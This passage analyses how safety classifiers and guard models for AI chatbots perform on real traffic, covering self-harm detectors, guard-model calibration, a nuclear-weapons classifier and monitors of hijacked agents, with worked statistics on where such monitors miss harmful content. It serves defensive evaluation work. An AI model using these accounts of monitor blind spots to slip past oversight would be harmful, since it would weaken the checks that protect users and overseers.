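To test the effect of machine rewording, the researchers had a model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the original detector on them. Sensitivity fell from 96% to 70%, while the false alarm rate hardly changed (1.8% to 1.9%). Machine rewording can therefore explain missed cases, but not false alarms.

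Even the missed cases may have occurred because the paraphrases changed the posts' meaning. Zhang and Ren argue that the meaning stayed the same, because more than 98% of the pairs scored above 0.8 on a numerical measure of similarity. But one pair they print scored 0.91 even though the paraphrase is less than half as long as the post and leaves out the writer's description of feeling alone. A paraphrased post is also a poor stand-in for a chatbot's reply, because it keeps the point of view of the person in distress.

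Results for hate speech suggest that a detector's performance on machine-written text depends on which model wrote it. *HateBench* (2025) tested eight detectors on human posts and on the output of six language models. All eight had a higher F1 on text from GPT-3.5 than on human posts. For seven of them, F1 was more than 0.1 lower on text from the newer GPT-4 than on text from GPT-3.5. One reason was that 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts contained profanity, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective API classified 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts correctly, but only 46% of GPT-4's. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) reran the comparison and found the same overall pattern.

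### The same words with a different meaning

Suppose someone posts, "I feel so alone and the suicidal thoughts won't stop," and a chatbot tells another user, "You are not alone. If you have suicidal thoughts, please call a suicide hotline." The post expresses distress and the reply offers help, but they use many of the same words. *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) lists "alone", "pain" and "suicide hotline" among the search terms that found tweets about prevention.

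A very simple classifier could start from even odds and multiply them by a factor for each telling word. The factor is the word's frequency in self-harm texts divided by its frequency in harmless ones. With invented frequencies, it might look like this:

| Word | SuicideWatch posts | Teenagers' posts | Factor | Harmless chatbot texts | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| suicidal | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 10% | 2 |
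| alone | 15% | 3% | 5 | 5% | 3 |
| hotline | 2% | 0.1% | 20 | 20% | 0.1 |

If teenagers' posts are the only harmless examples, the distressed post gets odds of 40 × 5, or 200 to 1. The supportive reply gets 4,000 to 1, because the word "hotline" also raises its odds. If the harmless examples come from chatbot texts instead, the post gets odds of 6 to 1 (86%) and the reply gets 0.6 to 1 (38%), so a threshold of 50% separates them.

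IBM's detector processes words in context, so it could have told the two apart, but its Reddit training data did little to train it to do so. Zhang and Ren do not break down the false alarms by wording, so it is an inference that the detector had learned the vocabulary, but other detectors also have trouble with this kind of text. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter from their company, Verily. In Verily's own simulated dataset, the harmless messages were about matters such as appointments and billing, and the filter wrongly flagged 0.8% of them. In a set of messages about mental health from Aegis2.0, it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. If 2% of messages were real crises, the filter's PPV would be 72% with the 0.8% false alarm rate and about 12% with the 14% rate.

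### Retraining on the logs

To test the second hypothesis, Zhang and Ren ran the original detector on the logs and had people check the texts it flagged. They added a selection of the false alarms to the training data as a third class, "neutral", which counts as harmless when the detector is in use. They also built a two-class version in which the false alarms replaced the teenagers' posts. On the 20,000 log texts, the published percentages imply these counts:

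| Version | Caught, of 89 | Harmless texts flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 74 | 30% |
| Three classes | 83 | 18 | 82% |
| Two classes | 85 | 28 | 75% |

The three-class version recovered nearly all of the lost sensitivity, reaching 93% compared with 96% on Reddit, and cut false alarms by three quarters. This supports the second hypothesis but doesn't isolate it, because the logs added both new topics and machine-written text.

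Extra harmless examples usually make a classifier flag less, so it is not obvious why the detector also missed fewer cases. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes the IBM system that includes the detector, reports that the self-harm class also received confirmed cases from the logs. That would help the three-class version catch more cases, but the two-class version missed even fewer, and Zhang and Ren describe it as learning self-harm only from Reddit. Perhaps the teenagers' posts had taught the original detector to treat any text unlike a SuicideWatch post as harmless.

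After retraining, the test on the logs is only internal validation. Zhang and Ren do not report whether they kept the 20,000 test texts out of the training set. If the training set included them, the false alarm figures are too favourable.

### OpenAI's two domains

OpenAI had faced a similar problem with its moderation tool. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* that models trained on public datasets did badly on production traffic, the text that customers sent through OpenAI's models. Public examples were usually short and often came from Twitter or Wikipedia, while production texts were much longer and often included worked examples for the model to imitate.

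They treated the two sources as separate domains and tried to make the classifier rely on features common to both. A second network, the critic, gives every text a score based on the classifier's internal features, and learns to make the average scores of the two domains as different as possible:

$$L_d = \left| \text{mean critic score}_{\text{public}} - \text{mean critic score}_{\text{production}} \right|$$

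The classifier learns to minimize its ordinary error plus 0.01 times this gap, so it avoids features that reveal the domain. This method, called domain-adversarial training, needs production texts but no labels for them. The first of Fomin's seven repairs uses the same idea.

The table shows the AUPRC on production traffic:

| Category | Public data | Public data, adversarial training | Public, synthetic and production data | Same data, adversarial training |
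|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.529 | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.730 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

Trained only on about 90,000 public examples, the model was very poor at finding self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised its score only to 0.086. The score improved much more with 60,000 labelled production texts. Adversarial training helped a lot before those labels were available, but little afterwards.

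The public data was still useful at the start because it gave OpenAI a first model to help find production texts worth labelling. In an experiment with three rounds of about 2,000 texts each, 0.09% of randomly chosen texts (roughly 5) concerned self-harm, compared with 1.85% (roughly 111) of those chosen with the model's help. OpenAI's selection mixed high-scoring texts with random ones and ones the model was unsure about, so it could also find cases the model had missed. IBM's annotators looked for new training examples only among texts the detector had already flagged.

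The model also learned spurious patterns from the public data. It gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful examples were short tweets. It could rate the phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful. Markov and colleagues warn that academic data may lower performance once a company has enough labelled data of its own. They published no results for a model trained on production data alone, so the size of any such drop is unknown.

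### From the specialist centre to general practice

Doctors have the same difficulty when a diagnostic model moves from a specialist centre to general practice. The model uses the same symptoms in both places, but another doctor has usually referred the specialist's patients because they seemed likely to have the disease. SuicideWatch users are also a selected group. They chose the forum because of what they were going through, and "suicidal" there usually describes the writer. In a chatbot's logs, the word may come from a student's essay or a reply offering help.

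One example is the Wells rule, which helps doctors judge whether a patient may have a blood clot in the lung. Hospital doctors can safely rule out a clot by combining the rule with a laboratory blood test, according to *Excluding pulmonary embolism in primary care using the Wells-rule* (Lucassen, Douma and colleagues, 2010). The study used data on 2,701 outpatients to estimate what would happen if general practitioners combined the rule with a quick test. With one such test, the strategy was safe only at a lower cut-off for the rule. The quick test's sensitivity of 85% is probably part of the reason, so the change of patients does not fully explain the result. According to *Clinical decision rules in primary care*, general practitioners in some countries use their own rule for clots in the leg, the Oudega rule.

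A hospital study of self-harm is a closer parallel. In *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes*, Chen, Rajaram and colleagues (2026) built a detector at a large Melbourne hospital and tested it unchanged at two others. Its sensitivity held up at both, at about 84%. Its PPV was 84% at the original hospital, 81% at a regional hospital and 71% at Sunshine Hospital in Melbourne's western suburbs.

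The difference in prevalence (1.7% of notes at the regional hospital, 1.1% at Sunshine) explains most of the gap between the two outside hospitals. The published figures imply that their false alarm rates were similar, at about 0.33% and 0.37%, compared with 0.22% at the original hospital. Many of the false alarms that Chen and colleagues reviewed were notes that mentioned self-harm in ways the labelling rules excluded, such as an earlier episode or a threat the patient had not acted on.

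### What local retraining leaves open

Retraining on local data gives a detector examples of how alarming words appear in harmless local texts, but it does not always improve how well the detector ranks texts. When Chen and colleagues retrained the last stage of their detector on Sunshine's own notes, its PPV rose from 71% to 81% and its sensitivity fell from 85% to 77%. The AUPRC hardly changed (0.816 to 0.824), so raising the threshold without retraining might have had much the same effect.

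A good result after retraining also doesn't show how well the detector will work on the next product. Zhang and Ren also tested their detector on about 6,000 submissions to InstructLab, an open-source project in which people contribute examples for training language models. The three-class version wrongly flagged 0.18% to 0.32% of the harmless submissions, two to three and a half times its rate on the logs. It caught every self-harm case, but the submissions included too few to measure sensitivity well.

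On ToxicChat and OpenAI's public dataset, the retrained detectors had high accuracy but low sensitivity and PPV. Zhang and Ren blame the benchmarks, which contain few self-harm cases and some doubtful labels. In one ToxicChat prompt labelled as self-harm, a user asks how to encourage a wife who wants to gain weight. But the rarity of self-harm cases does not explain the low sensitivity. The detectors may work less well on other people's prompts.

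OpenAI's tool also performs differently across datasets, even though it was developed with production data. Nelson and colleagues found that a later version caught 88% of the crisis messages in Aegis2.0 but 42% of those in Verily's dataset, partly because Verily's definition of a crisis includes categories that OpenAI's policy does not cover.

Even within one product, the texts change when a company replaces its language model, as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shows. DeLuca and colleagues report that IBM periodically updates its detectors with new production data. This can keep them suited to IBM's traffic, but not necessarily to another company's.

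## Whether guard models' probabilities can be trusted on new data

IBM and OpenAI could retrain their own detectors on local texts, but a company that downloads an open guard model often uses its scores unchanged. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance that a prompt is harmful only if the model is well calibrated on the company's own traffic. In hospital models, calibration usually holds up less well on new data than discrimination does.

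Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. They used seven public sets of prompts, four sets of chatbot responses, and one set of jailbreak attacks with the replies. Six of the models classify both prompts and responses, and the other three classify only responses.

Before a guard model writes "safe" or "unsafe", it computes a number called a logit for every token it could write. Liu and colleagues took the logits *z* of those two words, ignored all the others, and converted the two into a probability:

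$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

The log-odds of "unsafe" are its logit minus the logit of "safe". If the logits are 3.2 and 1.0, the log-odds are 2.2 and the probability of "unsafe" is 90%.

### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the model's confidence, which is the probability of whichever label the model chose and is therefore at least 50% when there are two labels. The researcher sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct predictions in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin. Liu and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. An invented example with 1,000 prompts needs only three:

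| Average confidence | Prompts | Share correct | Gap (points) | Gap × share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 200 | 70% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 98% | 700 | 83% | 15 | 10.5 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 13 points. This imaginary classifier is overconfident in every bin.

The real ones were often worse. These are the ECEs of the six models that classify both prompts and responses:

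| Model | Prompts, average | Prompts, best and worst test set | Responses, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 4.4 to 33.8 | 18.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 7.6 to 33.4 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 22.0 | 8.2 to 59.4 | 19.4 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 22.7 | 8.0 to 50.5 | 26.1 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 12.2 to 34.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 9.0 to 68.1 | 22.7 |

MD-Judge had the lowest average calibration error on responses, at 11.4, but Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10 as poor. They attribute much of the error to overconfidence, because Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard assigned a confidence above 90% to most of their verdicts on WildGuard's test prompts.

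Overconfidence cannot be the whole explanation, though. Confidence never exceeds 100%, so overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the model's error rate. All 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests are harmful, and Llama Guard missed 13 of them, so overconfidence can explain at most 13 points of its ECE of 32.6. Every "unsafe" verdict on this test set is correct, so any confidence below 100% in those verdicts counts as calibration error. At least 19 points of the ECE must come from this underconfidence.

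The same applies to the jailbreak attacks. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 on the attack prompts but an ECE of 34.9, and Liu and colleagues see this as a warning about its reliability. If all of those prompts count as harmful, WildGuard caught about 87% of them, so overconfidence explains at most 13 of the 35 points. Across the six models, the ECE averaged 51 on the attack prompts and 20 on the replies. Liu and colleagues suspect that the prompts differ more from the training data than the replies do. Part of the difference could also arise because nearly all the prompts are harmful, while the replies are a mixture of harmful and harmless.

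Calibration also varied with the chatbot that wrote the replies. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5 on replies from Llama 2 and 49.4 on replies from Solar, and WildGuard's ranged from 9.2 to 37.3. These groups had only 33 to 69 replies each, and ECE tends to come out too high in small samples. For example, if a bin holds six replies with a confidence of 80%, the share correct can be 67% or 83% but not 80%. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on replies from many chatbots perform better on replies from new ones. WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers had the lowest average ECE, but the attack data was the HarmBench validation set, so two of the three were tested on their own developers' data.

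### What one error figure leaves out

Medical researchers usually show calibration by plotting the observed frequency of disease against the predicted probability. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. Researchers also report the calibration slope, along with the calibration intercept, which shows whether predictions are too low or too high overall.

ECE throws away that information, because a 2% and a 98% probability of harm both count as 98% confidence. In the invented example, 700 prompts had that confidence and the classifier got 119 of them wrong. Suppose it had given 400 of them a 2% probability of harm and the other 300 a 98% probability. Two very different classifiers fit this description:

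| | Harmful among the 400 scored 2% | Harmful among the 300 scored 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 119 | 300 |
| Classifier B | 0 | 181 |

Models A and B have the same expected calibration error (ECE), but A's probabilities are too low and it lets 119 harmful prompts through, while B's are too high and it blocks 119 harmless ones. A calibration plot or the calibration intercept would show this difference.

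Llama Guard 3's expected calibration error (ECE) was similar on two datasets, but it missed far more harmful responses on one and flagged far more harmless responses on the other. On BeaverTails, its ECE was 32.3, and it missed 46% of the harmful responses and flagged 4% of the harmless ones. On HarmBench, its ECE was 27.2, and it missed 4% of the harmful responses and flagged 35% of the harmless ones.

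*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared general-purpose language models and guard models on the same items from seven benchmarks. Of the five general-purpose models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but missed 54% of the harmful items. Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless items, had an ECE of 3 points on harmful items and 73 on harmless ones. This split shows the direction of the errors, but it is not a fair test of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier can do badly on it. If such a classifier gives 100 prompts an 80% probability of harm, 20 of them are harmless, and it is wrong about all 20 with 80% confidence.

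ECE also does not distinguish well between a wrong verdict at 99% confidence and one at 99.99%. Log loss does, because it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, which is 4.6 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for 13 guard models on seven datasets. Llama Guard 4 had a slightly lower average ECE than the largest Qwen3Guard (12.7 against 13.8), but its log loss was 3.5 times as high (1.69 against 0.48). That Qwen3Guard was the best of the 13 models at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, although seven others had a lower ECE.

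### Three repairs

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to correct the probabilities without retraining the guard model.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number *T*, the temperature. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) writes it for guard models as

$$\text{logit}(p_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\text{logit}(p_{\text{old}})}{T}$$

In temperature scaling, the developer runs the guard on labelled examples and picks the temperature, *T*, that gives the lowest log loss. A *T* of 2 halves the log-odds, so 90% becomes 75%. This is the same logistic recalibration used for the cardiovascular models, except that the slope is 1/*T* and the intercept is fixed at zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same point about Platt scaling, the machine learning name for logistic recalibration. Because the intercept is zero, temperature scaling leaves 50% unchanged and never changes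 a verdict at that threshold.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The developer gives the guard a blank input, such as a single space, and treats any leaning toward one label as bias. Llama Guard gave a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe, and so a 24.5% probability of being harmful. If it gives another prompt a 40% probability of harm, the developer divides 0.40 by 0.245 and 0.60 by 0.755, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises the probability of harm to 67%.

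Batch calibration does the same but replaces the blank with the guard's average probabilities over a batch of real, unlabelled texts. Both methods multiply every text's odds by the same factor, so they change the intercept but not the slope.

The table shows the average ECE over the models, calculated from the published results:

| Repair | Prompts, six models | Prompts, without WildGuard | Responses, nine models |
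|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 22.4 | 21.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 20.5 | 21.8 | 19.8 |
| Contextual calibration | 21.5 | 20.9 | 26.4 |
| Batch calibration | 25.7 | 26.5 | 21.4 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works better for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. The evidence for the claim about responses is reasonably good, since temperature scaling helped eight of the nine models. The claim about prompts depends on the prompts tested. Contextual calibration slightly lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) of five models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4 to 24.1.

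WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so after the correction it flagged any prompt it had originally given more than a 0.5% probability of being harmful. Its ECE fell almost to zero on the two sets that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 19.8 to 39.0 on ToxicChat, where 13% of prompts are toxic. The calibration of Llama Guard 2 and 3 also improved on the harmful sets and worsened on ToxicChat. The ToxicChat result is more relevant to a product with mostly harmless traffic.

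The gain from temperature scaling on prompts is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues chose each temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that is also one of the seven sets in the average. The average ECE on the other six did not improve. Local examples worked much better. A temperature chosen on 100 examples from WildGuard's training data lowered Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuard's test prompts from 28.6 to 19.9, while the temperature from XSTest lowered it to 26.0.

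Hu reports far larger gains, with temperature scaling cutting the ECE of six general models to between a third and a sixth of its original value. But Hu chose the temperatures on half of the pooled items and tested them on the other half. Both halves drew on the same seven benchmarks, so this was only an internal validation of temperature scaling.

### When harmful prompts are rare

None of the three repairs deals properly with prevalence. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on data in which half the prompts are harmful. Of the prompts that score 0.9, nine in ten are harmful, so harmful prompts are nine times as likely as harmless ones to get that score. For example, 9% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones might get it.

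If 1% of real traffic is harmful and nothing else differs, then among 10,000 prompts, 9 of the 100 harmful ones and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones score 0.9. A prompt with that score therefore has a 9 in 108 chance of being harmful, or about 8%.

The general correction multiplies the odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old, where π is the prevalence:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{new}} = \text{odds}_{\text{old}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}} / (1 - \pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}} / (1 - \pi_{\text{old}})}$$

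Going from 50% to 1% divides all odds by 99:

| Score | Right probability at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

This is a change of intercept, which temperature scaling cannot make. Even a very large *T* only lowers 90% toward 50%. Batch calibration does change the intercept, but in the wrong direction. If the guard's average probability of harm on real traffic is 2%, which may be about right, batch calibration treats this as a bias toward "safe" and multiplies the odds of harm by 49. This raises a prompt's probability of harm from 10% to 84%.

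Developers seldom state the prevalence of harmful text underlying their models' scores, but Lek and colleagues do. Their model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how probable a text would be if it were harmful with how probable it would be if it were harmless. They convert this comparison into a probability that the text is harmful by assuming that half of all texts are. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE of the 13 models, 8.8, but its ECE was 15.1 on a set of entirely harmless prompts. A company that knows what share of its own texts are harmful could substitute that share for one half with one line of arithmetic.

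The correction assumes that nothing else differs between the test data and real traffic. If real harmless prompts are easier to recognize than those in the test data, fewer of them will score 0.9, and the right probability will be above 8%. If real harmful prompts are subtler, the right probability may be below 8%. A company with enough labelled traffic would do better to estimate both the intercept and the slope, which worked well for the cardiovascular models.

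### Does a filter need more than a threshold?

A filter that only blocks or passes prompts needs a good ranking and a threshold. If a company sets the threshold on its own labelled data, as hospitals do for the Epic Sepsis Model, the scores don't have to be probabilities. Calibration also won't fix a poor ranking. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), temperature scaling roughly halved the expected calibration error of two prompt-injection detectors, but they wrongly flagged just as many of the difficult harmless prompts as before.

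Probabilities are more useful when the company has to set a threshold before it has labelled enough traffic. Suppose it weighs the two kinds of error, as in the net benefit calculation, and decides to block prompts with at least a 10% probability of harm. If the scores come from data in which half the prompts are harmful, and 1% of the traffic is harmful, the matching score is about 0.92. A threshold of 0.1 would block prompts with as little as a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

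Combining filters also requires probabilities, or at least scores on a common scale. If two filters calibrated on half-harmful data both give a prompt 0.9, and their errors are independent, the odds that it is harmful at 1% prevalence are 9 × 9 / 99, a probability of 45%. If the filters always make the same mistakes, the probability is only 8%. Companies often run a small filter first and send only its uncertain cases to a larger model. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) points out that this misses cases where the small filter is confidently wrong. It proposes adding a second small classifier to predict whether the larger model would improve the verdict. When the system could send 35% of cases to the larger model, choosing them this way raised accuracy by 2.8 points over choosing the most uncertain ones.

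Calibration also matters when a guard's confidence determines which cases people review. *UniGuard* notes that overconfident errors let harmful content skip review, while too little confidence in correct verdicts sends reviewers unnecessary cases. Every public guard tested in the paper had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 30 points on at least one unfamiliar type of input, such as records of an agent's actions or rules written by a customer. If reviewers can handle 500 cases a day, a company can send them the 500 least certain ones using only the guard's ranking of cases by certainty. To know how many errors remain among the rest, the company needs either calibrated probabilities or a labelled sample.

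In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) studied the harder case where privacy rules forbid anyone at the company to read the traffic. They trained separate models to estimate the probability that a guard's verdict is correct, and tested them by leaving out one of 13 datasets at a time. The models' ranking of verdicts carried over to the left-out datasets better than their probabilities did. The best combination had an AUROC of 0.78, but its ECE, the lowest of any combination, was still 21 points. With the best ranking for each of three guards, a company could accept 24% to 36% of verdicts automatically and keep the error rate among them at 10% or less. Faulkner and colleagues advise against reading the probabilities as estimates of accuracy in production.

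Other developers build calibration into training. *UniGuard* presents the same case to the guard as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's record. It penalizes the guard when its confidence in one version differs from the probability it assigns to the correct label in the others, with a larger penalty for overconfidence. On three benchmarks with unfamiliar types of input, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of a small Qwen3Guard by an average of 35 points.

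*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao et al., 2026) trained a guard to forecast whether an unfinished reply will turn out harmful. The chatbot wrote 16 continuations of each opening, and a judge model labelled each one. If the judge labelled 4 of the 16 unsafe, the guard's training target was 25%. On one dataset with Qwen3-8B as the chatbot, the new guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 2.5 points, compared with 9.8 for the strongest existing monitor. But the test prompts came from the same three sources as the training prompts, and the guard was trained to predict the judge model's labels. If the judge is too strict or too lenient for a company's policy, a guard that matches it perfectly will be miscalibrated in the same direction.

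## A nuclear-weapons classifier in live traffic

Anyone can download and test an open guard model, but AI companies keep private the classifiers they use for the most dangerous subjects. In August 2025, Anthropic published an account of a classifier that screens conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for attempts to get help with nuclear weapons. The company first tested it on prepared prompts and then ran it on real users' conversations, which were more varied than the prompts.

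### Who defined the harm

A private company cannot easily write a harm policy for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with the company.

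Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from the NNSA to generate test prompts, some concerning and some harmless. To protect users' privacy, the company generated these prompts instead of using real conversations. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, Anthropic refined its approach, and they repeated the cycle.

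This probably gives the classifier a better-informed reference standard than most guard models have, but Anthropic can't maintain that standard alone. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic in March 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Without the agency, Anthropic would find it hard to tell when the indicators were out of date.

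### The test on prepared prompts

The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones. It labelled the other 5.2% of the concerning prompts as benign (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025). Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were concerning, since the 3.8% of prompts labeled wrongly must all be concerning ones that the classifier missed (0.038/0.052 = 0.73). With 300 prompts, that would be roughly 220 concerning and 80 harmless.

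Eighty prompts are too few to show that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, although Anthropic took the absence of false alarms as a sign of this. By a common statistical rule, if *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 80 prompts the limit is about 4%, so the classifier could still wrongly flag, say, 3% of similar prompts. To show a false alarm rate below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

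The test was also an internal validation. The prompts came from the same indicators and generating process as the classifier, and Anthropic does not say whether it calculated the final figures on prompts it had not used to refine the classifier.

### What changed in real conversations

Anthropic deployed the classifier on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. A later step called hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless.

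The classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts that Anthropic's red team sent Claude as part of its routine work, without knowing that the classifier was running. This is useful evidence that the classifier works outside the prepared test. But professional testers' prompts may be more explicit than those of someone trying to hide a weapons project, and Anthropic does not report whether the classifier missed any of the red team's prompts. Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well in real traffic, but published neither a sensitivity nor a false alarm rate for that traffic.

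If the classifier ran on a random 10% of conversations, it could catch at most 10% of the dangerous ones, however accurate it was on that sample.

### One dangerous conversation in 10,000

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many conversations with Claude are about building nuclear weapons. Suppose it is 100 in a million, which may well be too many, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%:

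| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 1,000 | 1,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 998,900 | 998,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the classifier's 1,095 flags, 95 are correct, a PPV of about 9%. Accuracy is not useful here, because this classifier is right 99.9% of the time and one that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. For half of its flags to be correct, it could raise only about one false alarm per 10,500 harmless conversations.

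A specificity of 99.9% over all traffic can also hide poor performance on nuclear subjects. Most conversations have nothing to do with nuclear physics, and even a crude classifier will not flag those. If 10,000 of the million conversations touch on nuclear subjects and all the false alarms come from that group, the classifier is wrongly flagging about 10% of the harmless conversations in it. A crisis in the news could then triple the number of nuclear conversations without adding any dangerous ones. If the same classifier flags the same share of the new conversations, there will be about 3,000 false alarms and the PPV will fall to 3%.

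A second review, such as Anthropic's summarization step, can make the flags manageable. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms and kept every true one, the PPV would rise from 9% to 49%. But any dangerous conversation it cleared by mistake would count as a miss for the whole system. If it cleared one in ten of the dangerous conversations that the classifier had flagged, the system's sensitivity would fall from 95% to 86%.

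### Detectors of hijacked agents when attacks are rare

Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect of rarity on the detectors that they had trained to recognize hijacked agents. In the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. About half the sessions in their own test set were attacks. They did not discard attacks to make them rare, which had given much less precise estimates in an earlier version of the study. Instead, they measured sensitivity and the false alarm rate on the full test set and calculated PPV for lower attack rates by Bayes' theorem. They set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. The last column extends their calculation to an attack rate of 1 in 10,000:

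| What the detector uses | AUROC | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | PPV at 2% | PPV at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% | 0.03% |
| Behaviour and tool names | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% | 0.04% |
| Behaviour and the order of tool calls | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 0.15% |
| The words in the record | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | at least 77% | at least 2% |

Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the detector would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. The word-based detector raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, ten times as many as Anthropic probably had, but its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4%. That rate would be acceptable if 2% of sessions were attacks, but if only 1 in 10,000 were, about 98% of its alerts could be false.

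The rate of false alarms also depended heavily on the kind of harmless session. The detector that used behaviour and tool names wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of those designed to be difficult. At an attack rate of 2%, its PPV would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, 7.6% with the mix in the test set, and 3.9% if all of them were difficult. Conversations about nuclear weapons in the news are similarly difficult cases.

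AUROC also did not predict PPV for AlignmentCheck, the monitor that had worked on AgentDojo without training on it. Its Llama and Claude versions had almost the same AUROC on AgentDojo, but with the monitor's standard decision rule, the Llama version flagged 17% of harmless sessions and the Claude version flagged 4%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, their PPVs would be about 10% and 32%. On AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31% of harmless sessions, and its PPV at the same attack rate would be only 5%.

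### Why the number of misses is usually unknown

A company can measure PPV in live traffic by reading the conversations its classifier flags. It can't measure sensitivity that way, because nobody reads the unflagged conversations, which include the dangerous ones the classifier missed.

Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. Doctors order a biopsy for many men with a high result on the blood test for prostate cancer, but for few of the others, so cancers among the others go uncounted. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men have a high result. Biopsies of all 200 find 60 cancers, and biopsies of a random 80 of the other 800 find 4. Among the men with biopsies, the test caught 60 of 64 cancers, a sensitivity of 94%. But the 80 were only a tenth of the men with a low result, so that group probably has about 40 cancers, and the sensitivity is closer to 60/100, or 60%.

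The general remedy is to check a random sample of the negative cases and weight what it finds:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP + m/f}$$

Here TP is the number of confirmed cases among those flagged, *m* is the number of misses in the sample, and *f* is the fraction of unflagged cases that the sample covers.

Reviewing a random sample of negatives works for a cancer test because misses are common enough to find. In the million conversations, where the classifier's true sensitivity is 95%, there is about one miss per 200,000 unflagged conversations. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of these, they have a 95% chance of finding no misses, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 100%. If they find one, it counts as 100 misses because they read only about one in 100 unflagged conversations, and the estimate drops to 49%.

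A sample without any misses still sets a lower limit on sensitivity, by the rule of 3/*n*:

| Unflagged conversations read | Misses expected | Lowest plausible sensitivity if reviewers find none |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 24% |
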